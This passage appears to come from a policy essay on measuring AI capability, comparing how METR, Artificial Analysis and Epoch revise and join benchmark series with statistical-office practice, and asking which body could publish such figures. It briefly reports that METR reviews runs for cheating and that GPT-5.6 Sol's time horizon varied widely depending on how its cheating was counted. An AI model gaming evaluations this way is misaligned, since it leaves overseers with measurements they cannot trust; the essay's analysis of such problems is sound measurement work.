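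When a figure is withdrawn, there is no later value to compare it with, so nobody can calculate a revision. The ONS similarly withdrew its main labour force estimates in 2023, but it had produced those figures itself, whereas OpenAI is one of the companies ranked on SWE-bench. OpenAI's evidence against the benchmark looks sound, but a developer should not decide when a test of its own products no longer counts.

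| Correction | Who announced it | How | Kind | Where the old values are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | METR | Log entry, social media thread, later a detailed post | Unscheduled | In a chart in the later post, not in the log |
| ARC-AGI-3's scoring | ARC Prize | Changelog and article | Major, already in force in the changelog | In the March version of the paper |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | A new numbered version | Unscheduled, leading to a new version | Under the old version's name |
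| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | OpenAI | Public statements, with an audit for Verified | Withdrawal | Wherever developers published them |

None of these revisions was routine. Every one followed the discovery of a fault, so users could not plan for any of them.

### Revising without a fuller source

BLS can schedule its yearly revision of the payroll figures because it knows that the tax records will arrive. Without a source like that, a scheduled revision might have no corrections to make. BLS never re-anchors the unemployment rate because it has no complete count to check the household survey against. Decker points out that this is no reason to prefer the unemployment rate to the payroll figures, since the rate can still contain errors that nobody can find.

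Most capability series resemble the unemployment rate in that no full count will ever replace the estimate. This is true of Claude Opus 4.6, but the task lengths used to estimate its time horizon could still become more accurate, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

METR compared the estimates with human timings for tasks where it has both. About 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three. Averaging several timings of the same task reduces the noise. At the noise levels METR calculated, three successful timings would narrow the 80% range to a factor of about 1.8. A task that METR estimates at ten hours could plausibly take from two and a half to 40 hours. If three people averaged ten hours on it, the range would be roughly six to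 18 hours.

The new timings would probably lower the horizons of the strongest models. A task can reach the top of METR's list because somebody overestimated its length, so the tasks listed as longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated. A METR simulation that tries to remove the noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR is very unsure of this result and can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The central estimate is still a bigger change than the March correction.

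Human timings have an advantage over tax records because tasks don't change, so METR can time people on them years later. With those timings and its saved record of which tasks each model passed, METR could recalculate the horizon of every model in the series, including those their developers have withdrawn. Timing three people on each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take at least 624 hours of paid work, plus the hours of anyone who gave up.

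This would have limits. METR counts only successful attempts, so it can't time a task that nobody finishes. A few contractors are also a small sample, whereas the tax records cover nearly every employer. And the payroll revision measures the total error in the employment level, while better timings would remove only one source of error in a horizon, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger one. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a METR staff member, reports that only 19 software engineering tasks in the suite were longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Even with perfect timings, a horizon estimate in that range would still depend a lot on which long tasks were in the suite.

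A yearly revision of task lengths would be worthwhile because METR could announce the date in advance, which would help guard against accusations that it timed the revision to suit itself. METR began moving to a new task suite in November, so it would make more sense to start with the new tasks. It could set their revision schedule now and publish each time horizon with the share of long tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people.

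### Whether AI moves too fast for a calendar

A quarterly or monthly schedule seems too slow for a field in which the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. When central banks made the same complaint about official statistics, statistical offices responded with flash estimates, early figures based on incomplete data that the office expects to revise.

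Eurostat publishes GDP growth 30 days after the quarter ends and again after 45, 65 and 100 days. The second quarter of 2020 was especially hard to measure because shops and factories were closed across Europe. Eurostat put the fall in GDP at 11.9% after 30 days and at 11.4% after 100 days. An error of half a point would be bad in a normal quarter, but no government would have acted differently on the later figure.

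METR's evaluations can take less time than Eurostat's first estimate. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in about a day, but with restarts and checks the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Opus 4.6 appeared on METR's page about two weeks after its release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost eight weeks after. A 30-day deadline is therefore possible if METR has the staff and access to meet it, and the calendar itself wouldn't delay results.

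A flash estimate is only useful if the missing data resemble the data in hand. For AI, the step that takes human judgement is the review for cheating, which can change the estimate greatly. It did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an unreviewed flash figure for that model would have been useless. BLS bases its first estimate on answers it has already checked, from about 60% of participating employers. METR could similarly review a fixed subset of tasks first, publish a horizon from those, and publish the full-suite figure later. The subset would need enough long tasks to measure the strongest models, and the interval would be even wider than usual.

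Even with a simple quarterly release, delay would often mislead readers less than measurement noise. If time horizons double every four months, a figure three months old is too low by a factor of about 1.7, while METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Dangerous capabilities should be an exception. An evaluator that finds a model can break into hospital networks should tell the government that day, and the calendar needs a written rule for such cases so that nobody can use the exception for ordinary results.

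Publishing results a set number of days after each model's launch would suit AI better than publishing them every quarter. With fixed quarters, a developer could launch just after a cut-off and avoid comparison with its rivals for three months. An evaluator could instead promise a first figure 30 days after each launch and a revised one after 100. After a dozen models, it could publish the mean and mean absolute revision between the two dates, so readers would know how far to trust a 30-day figure.

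A schedule that starts at a model's launch does not cover models that a company keeps internal. Three internal models were central to METR's evidence that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled. Covering such models would require fixed dates and a right of access that METR does not have.

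## Changing the test without breaking the series

Release calendars and revision policies rely on the test staying the same from one release to the next, but AI tests usually change. Models reach the top scores within a year or two and the test makers replace the tasks, after which scores can rise or fall even if the models haven't changed. Statistical offices have the same problem when they measure prices, because people change what they buy, for example by switching from DVD rentals to streaming.

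### How a price index survives a new basket

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services. To change the basket, the office prices the old and the new one in the same period, the overlap, and scales the new basket so that the two agree in that period:

$$I_t = N_t \times \frac{O_v}{N_v}$$

Here *N* is the cost of the new basket, *O* is the index based on the old one, *v* is the overlap period and *t* is any later period. The fraction is the link factor. Suppose the old basket costs £100 in the first period:

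| Period | Old basket | New basket | Joined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | not priced | 100 |
| 2 (overlap) | £110 | £200 | 110 |
| 3 | not priced | £210 | 115.5 |

The link factor is 110/200, or 0.55, and 210 × 0.55 gives 115.5. An office that switched baskets without linking them would report 91% inflation in period 3. The new basket costs more mostly because it contains more. The link factor removes that difference and keeps the 5% rise in the new basket's price. BLS links baskets this way for the US consumer price index every January, with December as the overlap month.

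Errors can build up when an office joins many baskets in a row. Suppose coffee and tea each cost £1 a packet and shoppers buy ten packets of each. Coffee then goes on sale at 50p, and they buy 30 packets of it and ten of tea. In the third month coffee costs £1 again. The cost of the first month's basket falls from £20 to £15, so the index drops from 100 to 75. The cost of the second month's basket then rises from £25 to £40, or 60%, so the joined index climbs to 120. Every price is back where it started, but the index is 20% higher. Statisticians call this chain drift, and it is one reason offices don't change baskets every month.

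In AI, the overlap consists of models, because the maker of a test can run the same model on the old and new versions. Each model gives its own link factor. The maker can join the two versions with one number if these factors agree, but not if they differ by more than chance would explain.

### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228, up from 170. Most of the removed and altered tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or exploitable loopholes. METR also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because the old suite had too few to measure the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR also switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria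 to Inspect, which UK AISI develops.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some models had been too far behind the best when they came out to affect the trend. These seven show what happened to the estimates, in minutes:

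| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven ratios of new to old estimates have a geometric mean of about 0.96, so an average link factor would have changed almost nothing, even though the estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. Joining the suites at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would have put Opus 4.5 at 756 minutes on the old scale (320 × 8.5/3.6), while joining them at GPT-5 would have put it at 206 minutes. METR had measured 289 minutes on the old suite.

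Some of the scatter is noise. All of the seven new estimates except the one for the November 2023 GPT-4 fall inside the old 95% intervals. But as METR points out when it compares the trends, those intervals allow for an entirely different set of tasks. The two suites share 102 tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than that.

The estimated speed of progress changed too. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR describes the first change as 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means about 26% faster growth. For models released since 2023, horizons grew about 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one.

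The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It reused the old ones unadjusted, in effect applying a link factor of one. For GPT-4, the nearest model with both estimates, the new horizon was at least a third shorter than the old one. GPT-3.5's horizon might have fallen as much, and if so, the joined series understates the step up to GPT-4. METR marked the three reused points on its chart, so a careful reader can see where the series was joined.

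To find out how much of the change came from the tasks, METR ran three models on every combination of suite and software. The horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon on either software. For GPT-4o, changing either the tasks or the software alone cut the horizon by about a third, so there is no clear way to divide the fall between them. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 succeeded more often under Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them better. On the new tasks, the software made little difference to any of the three models. METR's conclusion that the tasks and random noise explain most of the change seems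 right for the individual horizons.

METR fitted the trend to 11 frontier models on the new suite but 17 on the old one. Refitting the old trend to the same 11 would show how much of the faster doubling came from the choice of models.

METR also concluded that it was now measuring something slightly different. The new tasks probably came from a different distribution of difficulty, which METR calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. Price statisticians have a rule for what goes into the basket, based on surveys of household spending. METR has no survey of the work people would hand to an AI, so it can't check whether its 228 tasks represent that work better than the earlier 170 did.

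### GPT-6 Astra on two versions of one index

Artificial Analysis changes its Intelligence Index far more often. Version 4 came out in January 2026, and the site's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* already uses version 4.3.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 when the model launched in early September. Within a week the index was on version 4.3, and Astra's score was 53.

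Artificial Analysis had made the test harder. It dropped GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions on which all six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96%, and added long office projects and document analysis. Then it moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and replaced a banking test with one on business workflows. The weight of tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% to 45%.

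Four other models in OpenAI's table also have scores on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis published in its announcement:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Link factor (old ÷ new) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | 1.24 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | 1.24 | 12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | 1.24 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | 1.15 | 8.2 |
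| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | 1.30 | 13.9 |

The factor for converting new scores to the old scale differs between models. It is 1.24 for all three Claude models, so the join would look safe if they were the only models compared. But that factor converts Astra's new score of 53 to 65.7, and Sol's factor converts it to 68.7, while Astra's measured score on the old scale was 61.2. Rounding can't explain the gap, because rounding the new scores to whole points changes each factor by only about 0.01.

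Subtracting a constant works better than multiplying, since every model except Astra lost between 12 and 14 points. But neither method fits Astra, the new model that readers most wanted to place, so using one factor for every model is not defensible here.

The ranking changed too, with Astra moving from fourth of these five models on version 4.1.1 to a tie for first on version 4.3. Its lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, accounts for nearly two points of the new lead because Astra beat Sol on it by 19.2 percentage points. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, a summary based on the older version, describes the two models' performance as "similar". On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the six-point gain without giving the index's version number or Astra's earlier score.

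Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index the day after the launch of Astra, a much-publicised model that looked no better than its predecessor on the old version. A suspicious reader might think this result prompted the change. Artificial Analysis said that it had been planning the next full version for months and had held updates back to keep the index stable through major launches. This is plausible, and GPQA Diamond had stopped distinguishing between the best models. But announcing the date of the change in August and publishing scores from both versions side by side would have answered the suspicion better.

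Changes like this also confuse anyone who saved an old number. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 7 June, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4 and shows eight developers with a model above 50. Six weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Opus 4.8 at 56 and reported that only two developers had been above 50 in early June. Artificial Analysis had most likely recalculated its June scores on a newer version of the index. That was right, but a reader who compared Opus 4.8's old 61.4 with Astra's 53 would conclude that AI had got worse over the summer.

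A series is easier to continue when the test changes only slightly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 in August, it mainly updated one test and the models that grade three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, so treating the two versions as one series was reasonable for nearly every model. But Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, almost as much as the three points that separated the top three models in July.

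A more basic objection to joining scores by ratio, which Lewis (2026) makes in *General capability*, is that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. A 5% rise in the cost of a basket has a clear meaning because pounds can be added and divided, but test scores don't work that way. If a model scores 95 on an old test and 50 on a new one, the link factor is 1.9, and a later model that scores 60 on the new test gets 114 on a scale that stops at 100. Lewis thinks benchmarks can still rank models roughly, but the Artificial Analysis index did not do even that across two versions.

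### Putting every test on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no link factors, because it estimates models' abilities and tests' difficulties together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Their formula is similar to the one METR uses for time horizons:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

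*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%.

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 2, and A has a difficulty of 1. Model X scores 50% on A, so its capability is 1. Model Y scores 88% on A, which puts its capability at 2, and 12% on B, which puts B's difficulty at 3. Model Z has taken only B and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. X and Z have never taken the same test, but Y's two scores place them on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks because it would do too little to link the benchmarks.

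The scale has no natural zero or unit, because predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same amount, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense language test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

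The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, close to what Zhu found with a plain average. The formula also treats each benchmark as a consistent test, although outside testers often ran different models with different harnesses.

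Old scores move because the formula estimates all capabilities and difficulties together. Suppose another model, W, scores 88% on A and 27% on B. Going by W alone, B's difficulty would be 2.5 instead of 3. The fit gives about 2.75, and Z's capability drops by the same amount, though nobody has retested Z. A new benchmark can also move old scores, because it adds evidence about every model that takes it. Ho and colleagues think their formula probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. Estimates for the strongest models depend most on those benchmarks, so they are the most likely to change.

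Price statisticians have this problem with scanner data, the records of what shops sell each week. The Australian Bureau of Statistics compares many months of supermarket prices at once, which largely prevents chain drift, but each additional month slightly changes the results for earlier ones. Because pensions and contracts depend on the published index, the office doesn't revise old figures and uses the new results only to add the latest movement. An AI index could do the same, or it could revise everything and keep each published version. Revising is better for research because the latest estimates use the most evidence. But a government that writes a threshold into a rule needs a figure that won't be revised, because otherwise a model could cross the threshold when somebody tests a different model.

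The method can also be applied task by task, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they refitted METR's data. Their horizons predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The 102 tasks that METR left unchanged could serve as anchors between the old suite and the new one, much as examiners reuse a few questions to compare one year's students with the next. The anchors need to be protected, because if developers train on similar tasks, the anchors become easier for new models and this appears in the fit as a general gain in capability.

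### Rules for a join

Before retiring the old version of a test, its maker should run both versions on several models, ranging from weak to strong and from more than one developer. Three Claude models gave the same conversion factor between versions of the Artificial Analysis index, but a second OpenAI model gave a different one. The work is urgent because developers withdraw models. METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and an early GPT-4 with the old software because both models were about to be withdrawn.

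Some models are unsuitable for linking the old and new versions of a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR (2026) counted cheating, so a link factor based on Sol would be worthless. A model that scores close to zero or full marks on either version is just as useless, because its score is a poor measure of its ability.

The maker should then publish both versions for a fixed period, perhaps until the next two or three major models have scores on each. Artificial Analysis could have shown versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 in adjacent columns, and readers would have seen that Astra's score had changed differently from its rivals' scores. Running both versions costs money, but much less than building the new tests did. Every quoted score should include its version number, and every chart should mark where the version changes. METR already does much of this, listing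 its original estimates beside the current ones.

A test maker that changes its tasks and its statistical method together should also measure the effect of each change separately, as METR did with its software. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses longer tasks and its own modelling method, called MCI. Applying MCI to the Time Horizon 1.1 results would show how much of any change in the trend comes from the new method.

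Frequent small changes can cause drift. Link factors of 1.24 and 1.30 differ by about 4.5%, and five errors of that size in the same direction would add up to about 25%. The Artificial Analysis index changed version at least five times in 2026. An index maker can avoid drift by recalculating every model on the latest version, but this is impossible for models that no longer run.

### When to end the series

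Sometimes the old and new versions of a test can't be joined honestly. The clearest case is a saturated test, which leaves no measurable range in which to compare the two versions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. If METR had waited until every current model passed almost every task, it could only have joined a new suite through older models, whose link factors might not hold for stronger ones.

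A maker should also end a series when the link factors disagree by more than noise can explain. For the Artificial Analysis index, that would have meant ending the version 4.1.1 series in September, with Astra at 61.2, and starting a new, unconnected series at 53. Readers would have lost a long chart, but that chart would have shown a fall or a leap depending on which model the maker used to join the two series.

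The other reason to stop is that the new tasks measure something else. Newsroom America reports that models are weaker at the open-ended tasks METR added in November, while some other capabilities are still improving exponentially. Combining both kinds of task in one horizon would lower it even while models are improving quickly at automatically checked tasks, and readers could mistake the change of tasks for a slowdown in AI. METR should give judged tasks their own series and name, and keep the old horizon for automatically checked ones.

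Ending a series gets harder as people come to depend on it. Britain's Retail Prices Index lost its National Statistics designation in 2013 because its formula tends to overstate inflation, but the ONS still publishes it, since government bonds and many pensions are tied to it. From February 2030, the ONS will keep the name but calculate the index using the methods of a better one. Few contracts or laws refer to a particular AI capability score yet, so a maker who needs to end one can still do so with little disruption.

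## Which body could hold the role

Somebody has to decide when to end a series, which harness produces the headline score and whether a company's complaint about its score is justified. For US unemployment, the International Conference of Labour Statisticians sets the definition, the Census Bureau interviews the households and BLS publishes the rate. In AI, one organisation often does all the work. METR defined the time horizon, chose the tasks, ran them, published the results and found the mistake in its own curve-fitting.

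### Four jobs

The role consists of setting definitions, running tests, publishing the series and checking the publisher. Setting definitions takes patience and agreement between parties with different interests, but almost no computing power. Running tests takes engineers, a lot of computing power and early access to models, and testers need to stay on good terms with developers to get that access. The publisher has to maintain the release calendar and the records, revise openly and publish awkward figures on the promised date. The checker needs the standing to criticise the publisher and nothing to lose when the series looks bad.

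One body can safely do some of these jobs together. BLS helps write the international definition of unemployment and also publishes the US rate, but the definition changes too rarely for BLS to adjust it to suit a particular month's figure. A tester that can rewrite the definition after seeing the results is more worrying. So is a publisher that checks its own work, because nobody can count the errors it misses.

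Splitting the jobs among four bodies also has drawbacks. They can blame one another for a bad number, and each handover takes time when a first figure is due within weeks of a model's launch.

### The Office for Statistics Regulation

In Britain, a separate office, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), assesses figures from the ONS and government departments against the UK Statistics Authority's code of practice. OSR is the Authority's regulatory arm. Figures that pass get the label "accredited official statistics", formerly "National Statistics". OSR can remove the label, and it writes public letters when a producer makes a mistake or a minister misuses a number, but it can't order a producer to change or withdraw a figure.

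A recent case involving the ONS shows how this works. In the 2021 census for England and Wales, the ONS asked people for the first time whether their gender identity matched the sex registered at their birth. People who spoke English poorly were much more likely to say it did not, which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. OSR reviewed the results, and in September 2024 the ONS asked it to replace the estimates' accreditation with a weaker label, "official statistics in development", which OSR agreed to do. The labour force estimates that the ONS resumed in February 2024 carried the same label.

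Producers often ask for their own accreditation to be cancelled. In *Ed Humpherson to Andrea Prophet* (2026), a letter published in November, OSR's head agreed to cancel the accreditation of a report on adult social care in England because its producer had asked him to. Producers who downgrade their own figures probably do so partly because they know the regulator is looking. But a regulator that mostly agrees to requests may be reacting to events. The labour force survey's response rate had been falling for years when the ONS itself withdrew the estimates in October 2023.

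In UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026), MPs blamed that failure on a toxic culture at the top of the ONS, and criticised the Statistics Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for not acting when problems emerged. The board's chair and the National Statistician both stepped down during the inquiry. The same board oversees both the ONS and OSR, which checks the ONS's statistics. The Authority accepted the findings in November, and the government promised to look again at how the ONS is led, according to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026).

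OSR might be able to check an AI series without a new law. The 2007 Act's definition of official statistics includes those produced by government departments, and UK AISI is part of one. Its cyber series probably qualifies, although its department would have to request the assessment. Organisations outside government, such as METR, can apply the code voluntarily. They would not get the accreditation label, but critics could hold them to a published standard.

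### Statistical offices and a new agency

BLS and the ONS know how to keep a release calendar and revise in public, and foreign governments accept their figures. Neither employs people who test frontier models, and both are struggling with the work they already have. LBC's *ONS admits fresh error impacting upcoming jobs data* (2026) reports that the ONS admitted in June 2026 to assigning interviewers to the wrong survey, and that the labour force survey lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19%, as a result. Statistical offices can compel or persuade companies to answer because they promise never to publish a named company's data. A capability series has one row per model and names each developer, so an office that published one could not make developers that promise.

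A new agency modelled on the Energy Information Administration (EIA) could have the power to demand data and the right to publish without approval. Congress would have to create it, and it would start with no track record. EIA costs roughly $135 million a year. Staffing would be the harder problem, because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that covers most federal workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

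The Federation, a policy research group, proposes that the Commerce Department get round the cap by sponsoring a federally funded research centre. These centres are private organisations that work for a government sponsor under a long-term contract and set their own salaries. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one. A small centre with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Software Engineering Institute, a comparable centre with about 700 staff, has a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres took 12 to 18 months to set up.

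That would solve the pay problem but not the problem of independence. The department would set the laboratory's objectives, which under the proposal include promoting American AI exports. That mission would raise the same doubts about impartiality as the department's existing AI testing centre did when it evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Congress could instead hire the laboratory to run tests for an EIA-style publisher and assign export promotion to another body.

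### The government AI institutes

UK AISI is the strongest tester in any government. It has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, regular access to unreleased models and a published series on hacking. In December 2025 it published a broader report on trends across the models it had tested. But it has no statute of its own, it belongs to a ministry that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and its access to models depends on developers' consent. MPs warned in November 2026 that Britain was leaving critical safety decisions to the companies that build the most powerful systems, UK Parliament reported.

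The US Commerce Department's centre has the same legal weakness and less money, and its leadership changes in 2026 have made it unstable. Its coverage of developers is broad, though. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway objects that these agreements are voluntary and that the centre calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd description for an independent evaluator.

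The US government could use its purchasing to get data from developers without a new law. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* suggests that the Commerce Department's centre set up a public tier of tests and that agencies buy only systems that come with evidence from those tests, including the method and the margin of uncertainty. That would be an easy way to get developers to fill in the metadata they now leave out. But a developer could decline to sell to the government, and the evidence would cover the product on sale, not the stronger models inside the company.

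The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal power to obtain data of any body on the list. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and, since August 2026, fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The office has well over a hundred staff but has not produced a capability series, and the Act requires it to protect trade secrets. Because the office is a regulator inside a political executive, developers would answer its questions through lawyers.

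The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models also tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and finds that external evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. Agreeing on what "appropriate" means would do more for European measurement than adding another testing team.

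### International bodies

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and don't include China, already has the nearest thing to an official definition of AI capability. Its AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, rate AI on a five-level scale in each of nine areas, including language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. Level 5 corresponds to the hardest things that people can do. Experts place AI on the scale by reading published evidence, because the OECD has no testing laboratory and no power to demand data. The levels are too coarse to show a change from one model to the next, but they could stay in use as benchmarks are replaced.

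The UN has wider membership but less capacity. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on AI's risks and opportunities. The panel is modeled on the climate panel, which assesses other people's research, and it cannot run tests itself. The United States opposed its appointment. The panel could do part of the checker's job by judging whether a series is sound, but an annual report is too slow for settling disputes about individual models.

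Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, founded the international network of AI institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests to find out why different countries get different results from the same model, which is useful groundwork for common definitions. But it is a forum with almost no staff of its own, and it is only as independent as its member institutes.

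### METR, Epoch AI and MLCommons

METR and Epoch AI have the best public record of producing capability series. No government can instruct them, and both publish their methods, but neither can compel a company to do anything. Hatheway reports that METR accepts free computing credits from the developers whose models it tests, and Epoch has AI companies among its clients. Their other funding comes mainly from philanthropy, in Epoch's case largely from Coefficient Giving, which has long funded work on AI risk. A sceptic about AI risk could object to that funding as reasonably as a safety campaigner objects to OpenAI's contracts.

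MLCommons is an industry consortium whose MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer hardware trains and runs AI models. Chip makers submit results in scheduled rounds under published rules, and competitors review each other's submissions before release. MLPerf has a closed division, in which everyone must use the same model, and an open division, which allows changes. ARC Prize made much the same split when it began reporting GPT-6 Astra's results with both a standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness.

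MLPerf works because the submitters are rivals who understand the test and have good reason to catch one another cheating. Engineers do tune chips for the test, but chips, unlike AI models, don't recognise it or learn its answers in training. A chip maker that performs badly can also choose not to submit. A capability series cannot let AI developers opt out like that, so MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, would be better at building the shared test software than at deciding what to publish.

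| Body | Legal independence | Testing skill | Power to obtain data | Openness | Standing abroad | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing statistical office | Strong over methods; head weakly protected in the US | Low | Strong, but for anonymous data | High | High | Publishing |
| New agency on EIA's model | Strong if Congress legislates | None yet | Strong if Congress legislates | High by law | Moderate | Publishing |
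| UK AISI | Weak | High | By agreement | Moderate | Good | Testing |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | Weak | Good, few staff | By agreement | Low since its reports stopped | Low | Testing |
| EU AI Office | Weak: part of the Commission | Growing | Strongest today | Low: trade secrets | Strong in Europe | Obtaining data for testers |
| OECD | Fair: no one government controls it | Expert judgement only | None | High | High among members | Definitions |
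| UN panel | Fair: members serve personally | Expert judgement only | None | High | Widest, though the US objected | Reviewing the series |
| International network | Depends on members | Pooled | None of its own | Moderate | Good | Comparing methods |
| METR, Epoch AI | Free of government, dependent on company access | High | None | High | Good among researchers | Testing, rival series |
| MLCommons | Controlled by industry members | High for benchmarks | Members volunteer results | High | Good in industry | Shared test software |

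None of the bodies with strong legal powers has both the skill to test frontier models and a record of publishing the results. The three proposals below are meant to fill this gap through company funding, assigned auditors or deeper access.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for the most capable AI models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that industry provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive staff and computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

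Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers could sell a model in the United States only if it passed. The body would also set the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and replace saturated tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. It would first write the tests in consultation with developers and later build secret ones of its own.

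This covers definitions and testing, but Hassabis does not propose that the body publish its results. A test that decides whether a model can go on sale doesn't need results that are comparable over time, whereas a capability series that changed tasks every quarter would need its old and new results linked four times a year. He adds that being named a Frontier Lab would carry prestige. Some developers would therefore want to score just above the threshold, while others would want to score just below it to avoid the review.

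The plan won quick support from Microsoft's chief executive, and even from David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of tech regulation. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. He also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that pay for it. A consultancy called SLCG found that FINRA applied a new "restricted" label for risky brokers to nobody in the label's first year, though at least 13 firms seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has an interest too.

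Those complaints are about punishment, and a measuring body would not fine anybody. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, offers a better comparison with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies whose debt they rated. A rating is a measurement, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Under that system, customers don't have to ask for better ratings, because the agency knows they can go elsewhere next time.

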